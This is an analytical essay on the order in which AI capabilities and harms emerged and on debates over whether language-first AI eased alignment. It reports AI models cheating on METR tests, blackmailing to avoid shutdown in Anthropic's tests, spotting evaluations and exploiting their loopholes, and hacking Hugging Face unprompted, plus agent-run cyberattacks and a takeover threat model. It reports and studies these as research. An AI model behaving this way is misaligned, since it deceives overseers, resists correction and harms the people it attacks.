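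Tolerance for error predicts the order in which capabilities arrived better than its reputation as a mere selling point would suggest. Errors are easy to tolerate in conversation and proof, because a user can ignore a bad answer and a mathematician can throw away a failed proof. The accuracy of the rule that error-tolerant tasks come first depends on how people would treat the risk of an AI choosing the wrong research direction. If they would find that risk unacceptable, the rule gets nine pairs of capabilities right and one wrong. If they would see it as about the same as the risk with code, the rule gets eight right and two wrong.

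Commercial demand predicts almost nothing about which capability comes next. Companies would make far more money from a robot that did all the housework than from a proof about prime numbers, but the proofs came first. Money does affect which problems companies work on, but almost every other capability on this list would also be valuable, so demand can't explain the order in which they arrived.

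### The best rule and its weakness

The best fit comes from combining two of these rules, ranking the capabilities by training data and breaking ties by automatic checking. This gets 12 pairs right and none wrong, and leaves only web tasks and household robotics tied. It also fits how models are trained, since pretraining on plentiful data gives a model its first competence and verifiable rewards then improve it on tasks that a program can check.

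But this rule was easy to find because the answers were already known. Someone who tries six rules on six capabilities, chooses the ratings and then combines the rules that fit best will nearly always get a good score. In 2016 OpenAI was taking the opposite approach, trying to train agents by reward before it had a capable language model. Few people emphasized automatic checking until 2025, by which time reinforcement learning on code and mathematics had begun to work.

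Whether AI will learn to choose research directions before robots master housework is a fairer test of the rules, because nobody knows the answer yet. The evolutionary rule predicts that choosing research directions will come first, since research is so new to our species. The combined rule predicts the opposite order, because a simulator can check whether the plates are in the cupboard, but it may take years to find out whether a research programme was worthwhile. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where reinforcement learning is hard to apply, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

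An automated AI researcher could settle part of this question. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards building one by March 2028. OpenAI means a system that works under human supervision, though, and if that system only carries out other people's ideas, it won't count for the evolutionary rule.

### Forecasting from trends

None of these rules gives a date, and most forecasters predict dates by extending a trend. Erdil argued in 2025 that this works reasonably well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, and badly for tasks it can't do at all. He points to a 2016 table in which Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, listed what AI could and couldn't do. The table did not include programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions, so nobody could have used it to extend a trend in any of them.

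A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, tested the first half of his claim. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast the best AI scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Start | Forecast | Result |
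|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Real faults in Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts for a fast-moving field. Two were almost exact, and only the one for Cybench was off by as much as 20 points. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents did not extend the trend on Cybench, and that others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

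The survey is less informative about predicting order. The forecasters correctly ordered five of the six pairs among the four benchmarks scored as percentages, but copying the order from the start of the year would have done just as well.

Predictions about the world outside the benchmarks were worse. The forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

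### How quickly the 2026 forecasts aged

Forecasters did worse with time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from April 20 to May 11, in which AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records) and members of the public predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. The longest reported when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median predictions were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

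On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year after 18 days. The experts' median forecast was 3 hours 24 minutes, and the superforecasters' was 3 hours 30 minutes. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best models passed both within about three more weeks.

The exact date is hard to give because the next measurement failed. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

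By November the median forecasts were almost certainly out of date. GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of about a working week. If the ratio between its 80% and 50% horizons is the same as Mythos Preview's, its 80% horizon is nearly eight hours, more than twice what the experts and superforecasters expected. Naam cites a much higher estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, reconstructed from a general index of AI capability. He argues that such estimates greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, but the forecasters were only predicting METR's measurements.

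The median forecasts are close to what the older trend would have given, and so don't reflect the recent acceleration. Starting from 1.5 hours in April, the older doubling time of 210 days gives 3.5 hours at the end of December. The 135-day doubling time of 2025 gives 5.6 hours, and the latest one, about 110 days, gives 7.5.

Forecasts of when AI agents would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours were also probably much too late. The median dates were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public, but the best agents were probably close to that level by the end of 2026.

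A forecast of what models can do without written reasoning became outdated almost as quickly. *Think Fast*, which used data up to April 2026, predicted that the 50% horizon for such tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* already puts Astra at around 15 to 40 minutes on the same tasks, with a full uncertainty range of 8 minutes to an hour.

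The errors went in both directions. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. In March, her guess was more than 100 hours. METR's November figure, about 40 hours if a working week is taken literally, is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess. METR used a different set of tasks, but her guess seems to have been too low in January and too high in March.

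### Why a correct order doesn't give dates

Forecasters can agree on the order in which capabilities will arrive but disagree by decades about the dates. Epoch AI contrasts Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is several decades away, with Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, whose median date was around 2031. They differ partly over how much can be inferred from benchmark scores about progress towards human-level AI, so even a perfect forecast of next year's scores would not settle their disagreement.

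Genewein and colleagues split the problem of predicting when capabilities will arrive into two parts, how much computation will be available and what that computation will be able to do. For the first, they estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together these multiply to about 11-fold a year, which they round down to ten. They consider the second part much harder to predict. They leave forecasts of general robotics out of their report.

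Erdil tried to estimate the second part in 2025. He assumed that finding algorithms as good as the brain's would take between the computation the field had already used, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and a theoretical limit of 10⁴⁵. That range contains 15 tenfold steps, and he treated success as equally likely at each. He expected the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the 15 steps and gives a 20% chance. He halved this to allow for mistakes in his model, leaving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thought the true figure was significantly higher, though he could not say by how much, because developers can make up for worse algorithms by spending more on training and running an AI model.

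## Which risks appeared first

Forecasters have struggled to put dates on capabilities, but the order alone already implies an order of harms. Each harm requires several capabilities at once, so it becomes possible only when the last of them arrives. If a harm h needs the set of capabilities R(h), and A(c) is the date on which capability c arrives, then:

earliest date of h = the latest A(c) among the capabilities in R(h)

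Telephone fraud with AI became possible well before automated break-ins, because break-ins also require knowledge of computer security and a system that can carry out dozens of steps. The models of 2022 could write well, but they couldn't break into a hospital's network and copy the records.

People can supply abilities the AI lacks, so the date a risk appears also depends on who is using the AI. The ratings in the table are judgements. They assume a user with no special skills, except in the last row, where the AI acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it. Concealment means hiding actions from people who are looking for them.

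| Harm | Fluency | Expert knowledge | Reliable action | Concealment | Physical action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and false information | Needed | Helps | No | No | No |
| Fraud | Needed | No | Helps | No | No |
| Flattery and emotional dependence | Needed | No | No | No | No |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Needed | Needed | Helps | No | Needed, but people do it |
| Cyberattacks run by agents | Needed | Needed | Needed | Helps | No |
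| Loss of control | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Disputed |

### Harms that need only fluency

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest experiment on persuasion. The researchers recruited 76,977 people in Britain and had most of them discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Afterwards each person rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group.

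A discussion with a model moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a short written message from the same model. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The most persuasive version shifted opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 among people who were initially opposed.

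The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. The methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A person in a debate can rarely check twenty statistics in ten minutes, so getting some of them wrong does little to make a model less persuasive.

Fraud requires even less, because the victim only has to believe one story for a short time. Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images is well documented, but that nobody has systematic data on how common or serious these harms are. It is therefore hard to say how much fraud AI has added and how much it has only made cheaper to commit.

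Flattery differs from the other two because nobody has to intend it. Developers train chatbots partly on what users and raters like, and people like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how much models flatter users and how that affects them. When given descriptions of things people had done, the 11 models they tested endorsed the behaviour about 50% more often than human respondents did, even when it involved deceiving or manipulating someone. In two further experiments with 1,604 people, some participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a model. Those who got the flattering version were more convinced that they were right and less willing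 to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

That last result is the most worrying for safety because it gives companies a commercial reason not to fix the problem. But the experiments measured intentions soon after the conversation, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone's friendships suffered.

Evidence on longer use is less clear. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and the kind of voice, not the amount of use, so the link may exist because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

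### Harms that need expert knowledge

The risk of AI helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon became a practical concern later than fraud did, as models approached expert level in science. A person trying to make such a weapon needs correct answers to specialised questions and can't tell when an answer is wrong, so a fluent model with shallow knowledge is little help.

The companies' decisions give the clearest date. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. Anthropic did this in May with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI in July with ChatGPT agent. The safeguards included filters that block dangerous questions and answers.

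Both companies acted as a precaution because they could not rule out that their models could enable an attack, but neither had proof. Testing this directly is difficult because no responsible researcher would let novices try to complete a weapon. Evaluators instead rely on written questions and harmless substitute tasks, which show what information a model can provide but not whether a beginner could use it to build a weapon.

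A would-be attacker also still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Robots can't supply that skill, since they can't yet reliably do simple physical tasks such as putting away toys. This offers some protection for now, although a person with laboratory training could do the physical work themselves.

### Cyberattacks run by agents

Hackers had used language models for years to write convincing emails and fragments of code. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described the first well-documented case of an AI system carrying out most of an attack, which the company attributed to a group working for the Chinese state. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for 80% to 90% of the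 work against about 30 organisations. The group broke into only a small number of them (Qasim, *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, 2025).

Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for misuse related to hacking. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for orchestration, the ability to get AI systems to work through an attack as a connected series of steps, rather than for technical skill. This fits the table well, since expert knowledge was widely available by then and the ability to act was scarcer. But the sample includes only people Anthropic caught, so it may be missing the most careful attackers.

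Attacks became far more common in the second half of 2026. In July, developers released ARTEX, an open-source tool meant for companies testing their own defences. The user sets a goal, and the software divides it into steps, runs programs and uses the results to choose the next step. Attackers adopted it within weeks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

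The same article describes two campaigns from that autumn. Microsoft found that a group aligned with the Chinese state had tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 customers. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing an organisation. The security company CrowdStrike linked another Chinese group to attacks on more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and found that the attackers had planted malicious software at nine of them.

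Nine out of 200 is a success rate of at most 4.5%. A company would not let an agent that unreliable pay its invoices, but an attacker can ignore the failures and use the nine successes. Even an agent that breaks into only 1% of its targets has an 87% chance of getting into at least one of 200, if the attempts are independent. The table's requirement of "reliable action" is therefore too strict for this harm. Attackers only need an agent that can sometimes finish a long task, and that ability arrived well before the reliability employers want. This is one reason misuse of agents can spread sooner than their dependable use at work.

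National statistics also show a sudden rise in reports of unauthorised access. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, which companies must notify of data breaches, received fewer than 200 such reports a month from April to June. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September. The commission then received 830 in the first 16 days of October, so the daily rate rose from about 10 in September to about 52.

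Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the commission's count doesn't separate them from ordinary ones. The count may also overstate the number of attacks, because one intrusion at a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports, but Xinhua notes that it leaves out financial and telecommunications firms. AI probably caused much of the increase, since the timing matches what other countries saw, though nobody has measured its share.

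Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), by the agency's technical staff, explains the change. The staff found that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their agents used tools already available to a typical hacker (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agents were faster, cheaper, more thorough and quicker to learn from failure. Good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

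Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had forecast an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had by then seen a surge in the discovery of software flaws but no matching surge in their exploitation. The two statements are compatible because attackers can use AI much more often while leaving many of the new flaws unexploited, especially when old passwords and forgotten accounts still let them in.

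On December 5 the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against governments, police and other targets around the world since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI named no victims and announced no arrests. Earlier that week the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. According to The Hacker News, CISA gave no total and did not distinguish attempts from successful break-ins. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the agents.

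CISA's statement came sooner than readers of the British warnings might have expected. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. American operators were already dealing with such incidents a few weeks later, although the public record doesn't show whether any caused serious disruption.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people can't stop or correct them. Its severe form requires every capability in the table except perhaps the last.

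yrimon, in *Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, a post on an online forum, breaks the problem into three requirements. The system must have a lasting goal that its many copies share. It must be able to get away with forbidden actions. And it must know how to build a more capable successor that keeps the same goal, since otherwise it has as much reason to fear the successor as people do. A system that lacks a shared goal would be much easier to contain, because people could use some copies to guard against others.

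The third requirement is open to question. One reader replied that an AI assistant might improve itself, or help people improve it, without first making sure its goals would survive. The post also treats the three requirements as both necessary and sufficient, which seems too strong because a system could meet all three and still fail if it had no money, computers or allies.

A second reader argued that an AI would have no interest in eliminating people until robots could maintain the power stations and factories it depended on. If so, the slow progress of robotics gives some protection against the worst outcome. But an AI could do enormous damage before robots reach that point by persuading or paying people to act for it, and it might not reason so carefully about its own survival.

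Evaluations have found some of the ingredients separately. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in an invented company and gave them access to its email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Some models chose blackmail in as many as 96% of runs. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave few other options, so the figure is weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use. The result does show that a model can pursue a harmful goal within a single task, which is far less than keeping that goal across copies and over months.

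Concealment has begun to appear too. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations more often than before. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every check and then act differently after release. So far, this mostly makes test results harder to trust. Recognising an artificial test is much easier than hiding a long operation from people monitoring the computers it runs on.

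The most serious public incident came in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out an intrusion into its systems from end to end (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI then said that its own models had done it during an evaluation (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). Unlike in the espionage campaign, the AI did real harm that nobody had asked for. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion and responded to it, so the incident falls well short of one in which people can't stop the AI.

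Qiao and colleagues similarly conclude that misuse, false information and damage to critical systems have already caused considerable harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood.

### Why some possible harms stayed small

The harms broadly appeared in the order the table implies. Fraud and flattery came with chatbots, concern about weapons came with expert-level science, and automated intrusions came with agents. This only weakly supports the idea, because the ratings were made after the outcome was known. Cases where a harm was possible but did not spread are more informative.

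Political disinformation is the best example. Fluent models were publicly available well before the many national elections of 2024, and commentators widely expected a flood of fakes. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said afterwards that AI content made up less than 1% of the political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections that year. Fact-checkers can miss AI-written text, and Meta has an interest in a reassuring figure, but no flood of fakes was visible.

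The persuasion experiment suggests a reason. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to talk with a model that was trying to change their minds, whereas a propagandist has to find voters who will do this voluntarily. Lies were already easy to write, so generating them with AI doesn't solve the harder problem of getting voters' attention. If millions of people come to discuss politics with a chatbot they already trust, that obstacle will disappear without any further gain in capability.

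Attackers' limited access to AI tools explains much of the delay in cyberattacks. Claude could do most of the work of an intrusion by the autumn of 2025, but attacks rose sharply only about a year later. By then, attackers could combine free software with what Martin describes as cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones. In an earlier assessment of the years to 2027, the NCSC had forecast that AI tools for intrusion would spread to a wider range of states and other groups.

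Such tools are hard to withdraw once they are public. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, removed ARTEX on October 8. Of the 8,427 ARTEX control panels counted on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and security teams, according to The Hacker News.

Incentives also affect which risks appear first. Criminals make money from fraud and stolen data, so they adopt whatever makes these crimes cheaper. Very few people want to cause an epidemic, which would also endanger the attacker. A capability that thousands of criminals want will be misused soon after it becomes available, while one that interests only a handful of people may go unused for years. But if a harm needs only one determined person, the fact that it hasn't happened yet doesn't show that the risk is low.

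Defences can delay or reduce harm, and AI improves them too. Horne said the maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. But the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker's agent can fail against 191 organisations with little consequence, whereas a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network causes the damage it was meant to prevent. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technical chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on.

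The agents used in today's attacks try so many things that they are easy to detect. The NCSC expects this may change if developers build quieter agents. Concealment, which is now merely useful to attackers, could therefore determine how serious the next wave of attacks is.

### Hammond's argument about disruption

The economist Samuel Hammond published *The Order of AI Risks Matters* with the Foundation for American Innovation in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. He argued that the main danger was social disruption, perhaps even the collapse of states, and that it would come before any takeover by a superintelligence.

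His reasoning starts from the fact that software can be copied. Once an AI system is better than every human expert, even if only slightly, a company can run billions of copies as workers. In the Solow model, a standard economic model of growth, doubling both labour and capital doubles output. Copying AI workers adds only labour, so capital becomes the limit. In a common textbook version, where capital receives a third of income, doubling labour alone multiplies output by 2^(2/3), an increase of about 59%.

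Hammond adds that AI can start to overwhelm existing institutions before it surpasses human level, and that people will need those same institutions to manage later risks. He concludes that if humanity mishandles superintelligence, it will probably be because it mishandled the weaker systems that came first.

The cyberattacks of 2026 support the claim about weaker systems. Agents that fail against most of their targets still kept several governments' security agencies busy, and Japan's government promised emergency measures. Nothing has yet happened on the scale Hammond described, with 5,000 years of economic history compressed into a couple of months. Qiao and colleagues describe the effects on jobs and education as accumulating gradually.

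Hammond's claim about the order is also weaker than it looks. He assumes that AI will transform the economy before anyone builds a superintelligence, but transforming the economy takes factories, vehicles and robots, and robots are among the last capabilities to arrive. Building a better AI mostly takes computers and research, and AI companies are automating their own research first. They could therefore build much more capable systems before most of the economy had changed much, which would give governments less practice than he expected.

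The Hugging Face incident is a small warning of the same kind. An AI system acted outside its developer's intentions in the same year that agents first became a serious problem for ordinary security teams. Disruption and early signs of loss of control have so far arrived together, so institutions may have to deal with loss of control before they have adapted to disruption.

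## Whether language before agency made alignment easier

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for it intend. The intrusion at Hugging Face shows that alignment can still fail. Safety researchers have argued since GPT-4 about whether such failures are easier to prevent because AI learned language before it could act as an agent. Most of them had expected these capabilities to arrive in a different order.

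### The agent that safety writers expected

Much of the early writing on AI safety came from the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Holden Karnofsky, an outsider deciding whether to recommend the institute to donors, summarised its case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). In his summary, an advanced AI would probably have a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, and would do whatever scored highest. It would be too powerful for people to stop. People value only a tiny part of what is possible, so a formula written without great care would lead to disaster.

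Suppose a food wholesaler gives such an AI the goal of cutting costs. If the formula rewards low spending, the best plan is to close the company. If the programmers add a condition that this year's sales must not fall, the AI cancels the fire insurance and stops servicing the lorries, because the damage comes later. Each correction leaves out something else the owners care about.

These writers expected a very intelligent AI to understand people. In its 2017 research agenda, MIRI cited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and said that a system could work out what its makers intended without adopting it as a goal. Similarly, people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

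One MIRI researcher later acknowledged that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 does before it matched people in general science. They had expected that understanding to come late, which would have left researchers almost no time to use an AI's grasp of language to help align it.

### Tool AI and agent AI

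Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver to decide. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would score highest, but the tool then explains the result to the user, while the agent carries out the action.

If an AI tool recommended that a wholesaler "cancel the fire insurance, saving $300,000", the finance director would cross it out. If an agent with access to the accounts made the same bad calculation, it would cancel the policy itself and leave the company uninsured.

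Karnofsky argued that nearly all existing software worked as a tool, so people should expect advanced AI to do so too. He also saw no reason for a tool to deceive its user, because it would not be trying to maximise anything.

Bostrom was less confident about oracles, his term for systems that only answer questions. According to Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Bostrom warned that an oracle might manipulate people into asking easier questions, and that people could misuse even a safe one.

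Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, has a different objection, that people won't settle for tools. Part of his argument is economic. As AI gets faster, people account for more of the remaining delay. Suppose the wholesaler's assistant needs one minute to review a supplier's contract and the director needs nine minutes to check its advice. An infinitely fast assistant would cut the total time by only 10%, but dropping the director's check would cut it by 90%.

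Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose to only give advice, so in principle it can always do at least as well as a tool. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. An agent can also choose which data to look at and run its own experiments.

Both men were partly right. For several years after 2020, the leading AI products were close to Karnofsky's tools, since they produced text and the user decided what to do with it. Companies then turned the same models into agents, largely for the reasons Gwern gave. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, adds that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers want that.

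Karnofsky's reassurance about deception has held up less well. Google Maps doesn't choose routes to please the driver. Like Google Maps, the overly flattering version of GPT-4o could not act in the world, but training on users' approval had still skewed its answers.

### Barnett's argument from understanding

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He distinguished two ways an instruction can fail. It may not capture what the person wants, or whoever receives it may not want to obey. His argument has four steps:

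1. MIRI's researchers had treated both problems as hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares compared AI to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room because Mickey Mouse told it only to fill a cauldron.
2. GPT-4 usually does what people mean, and can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person.
3. It gives these judgements when asked, so programmers could use them in place of a formula for human values.
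4. The problem of specifying what people want is therefore easier than MIRI had thought.

Barnett thought that getting an AI to adopt the right goal was still an unsolved problem. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that alignment is easy.

Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had always been talking about an AI's preferences, while Barnett's evidence concerned its predictions. He had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of. The complexity of human values matters, he argued, because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, and nobody knows how to put anything there reliably. He compared progress in understanding to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. They might be part of the machine if anyone could build it, but they don't make it more likely that anyone will.

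The way models learn gives some support to this distinction. Pretraining corrects a model when it wrongly predicts what an angry customer would write, but not what the model itself would do with a company's bank account.

Commenters then argued over whether an agent could rely on a language model's understanding of what is good. A programmer could give the agent a very short instruction, "ask GPT what is good, then do that." One critic replied that "phone a random person and ask" is just as short and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Another commenter answered that the person would be slow and would know little about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the agent and receive all the information the agent receives.

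A more technical objection is that a better understanding of the world may not make training more likely to produce the intended goal. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its chance of emerging. If the intended goal takes 100 bits and a harmful one that scores equally well in training takes 90, the harmful goal is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. If better understanding shortened the descriptions to 20 and 10 bits, the harmful goal would still be 1,024 times as likely. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, but the example shows that better understanding helps only if it makes the intended goal simpler relative to its rivals.

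The distinction between predicting and preferring is also hard to test. One commenter asked what evidence shows that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences, and MIRI's side had no experiment to cite. When the wholesaler's assistant only gives advice, predicting what a decent accountant would recommend and wanting to give decent advice lead to the same answer. The difference could appear once the assistant has access to the accounts and a reason to do something else.

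Yudkowsky's colleague asked how, concretely, good language ability would help people control a superintelligence. Neither side had a worked example in 2023, but developers have since produced one for much weaker systems.

### Goals written in English

In another essay from 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued from how people were then building agents. A "language agent" was a program that called a language model repeatedly and kept its goals, beliefs and plans in text files. Their main example was a simulated town called Smallville, where each character had a written life story and a daily plan. One character decided to run in a local election and spent the day asking his neighbours for their votes.

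They argued that this design reduces three known problems. One is reward misspecification, where the formula used in training doesn't match what the designers want. Researchers once rewarded a robot arm for raising the underside of a red Lego brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one, but it learned to flip the red brick over. Designers could instead tell a language agent to "put the red brick on the blue brick".

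The second problem is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but not elsewhere. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests in a maze where keys were scarce kept collecting keys it didn't need when they were plentiful. A language agent would know that keys are only useful for opening chests. The third problem is that people can't easily tell why a neural network does what it does, but they can read a language agent's plan.

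Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini applied this to the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the risk that people permanently lose control if someone builds AI with general human-level abilities. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith | With large reductions | With modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
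| Some systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They disempower humanity permanently | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All four** | **About 10%** | **0.05%** | **1.9%** |

The large reductions cut the risk about 200-fold and the modest ones about fivefold. The essay's overall judgement is a reduction of about tenfold.

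That takes a lot of confidence, because all the reductions depend on the assumption that the text governs what the agent does. Suppose the risk is 0.05% if the assumption is true and still Carlsmith's 10% if it is false. Reducing the overall risk tenfold then requires being about 90% sure of the assumption. At even odds, the risk is still about 5%.

The assumption that what drives an agent is written in its files has become weaker since 2024, because developers have made agents reliable largely through reinforcement learning on whole tasks. This training changes the model's weights, so part of what drives the agent is now there and not in any file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote that developers would invest in agents trained by reward if language agents performed worse, and urged them not to. In practice, developers combined the two approaches.

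If a developer trains the wholesaler's assistant by rewarding it when recorded spending falls by the end of the month, the assistant could earn the reward by paying suppliers a few days late, so that the payments are recorded the next month. Its goal file would still read "cut costs without harming the business", and its plan might read "improve payment timing". The director could understand both without learning that suppliers are about to stop delivering. This is the same problem as the flipped Lego brick, even though the assistant understands English. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests was similar.

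The essay also argued that the language model could hardly pursue aims of its own, because nobody told it that its output controlled an agent. Developers now train models to act as agents that use tools, so this protection no longer applies.

Part of the argument still holds, because people can still give an agent its task in ordinary language and read its notes, which was never possible with the systems that played Atari. Experiments have begun to test the separate question of how far people can trust a model's written reasoning.

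### Practice on weak systems and the planning overhang

The actual order also gave researchers years to practise on weak systems. This helps if strong systems have the same faults, the faults do little damage in weak systems, and the remedies keep working as systems improve.

Anthropic's blackmail tests are a good example of the first two. The executive the models threatened was fictional, so nobody was harmed, and Anthropic could investigate. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how the company traced the fault and greatly reduced it in later models. They say models are not yet capable enough for such a fault to be catastrophic. They have seen no sign of their remedies failing as models improve, but they have no systematic evidence on this.

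One worry, known as the planning overhang, is that developing language before agency made alignment harder. The name comes from "hardware overhang", a stock of computers that builds up before anyone has the software to exploit it. If agents had developed first, the early ones would have planned badly and known little about the world, and people could have learned from their clumsy mistakes. Instead, language models built up knowledge and planning skill while they could barely act. An agent that arrives later can use all of it at once, so the step from harmless to dangerous could be abrupt.

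The same reasoning casts doubt on some safety work. If researchers make a language model's plans more dependable, raising them from slightly below human level to human level, people gain little because they could already plan that well. A future agent with harmful goals gains much more if it would otherwise have planned badly.

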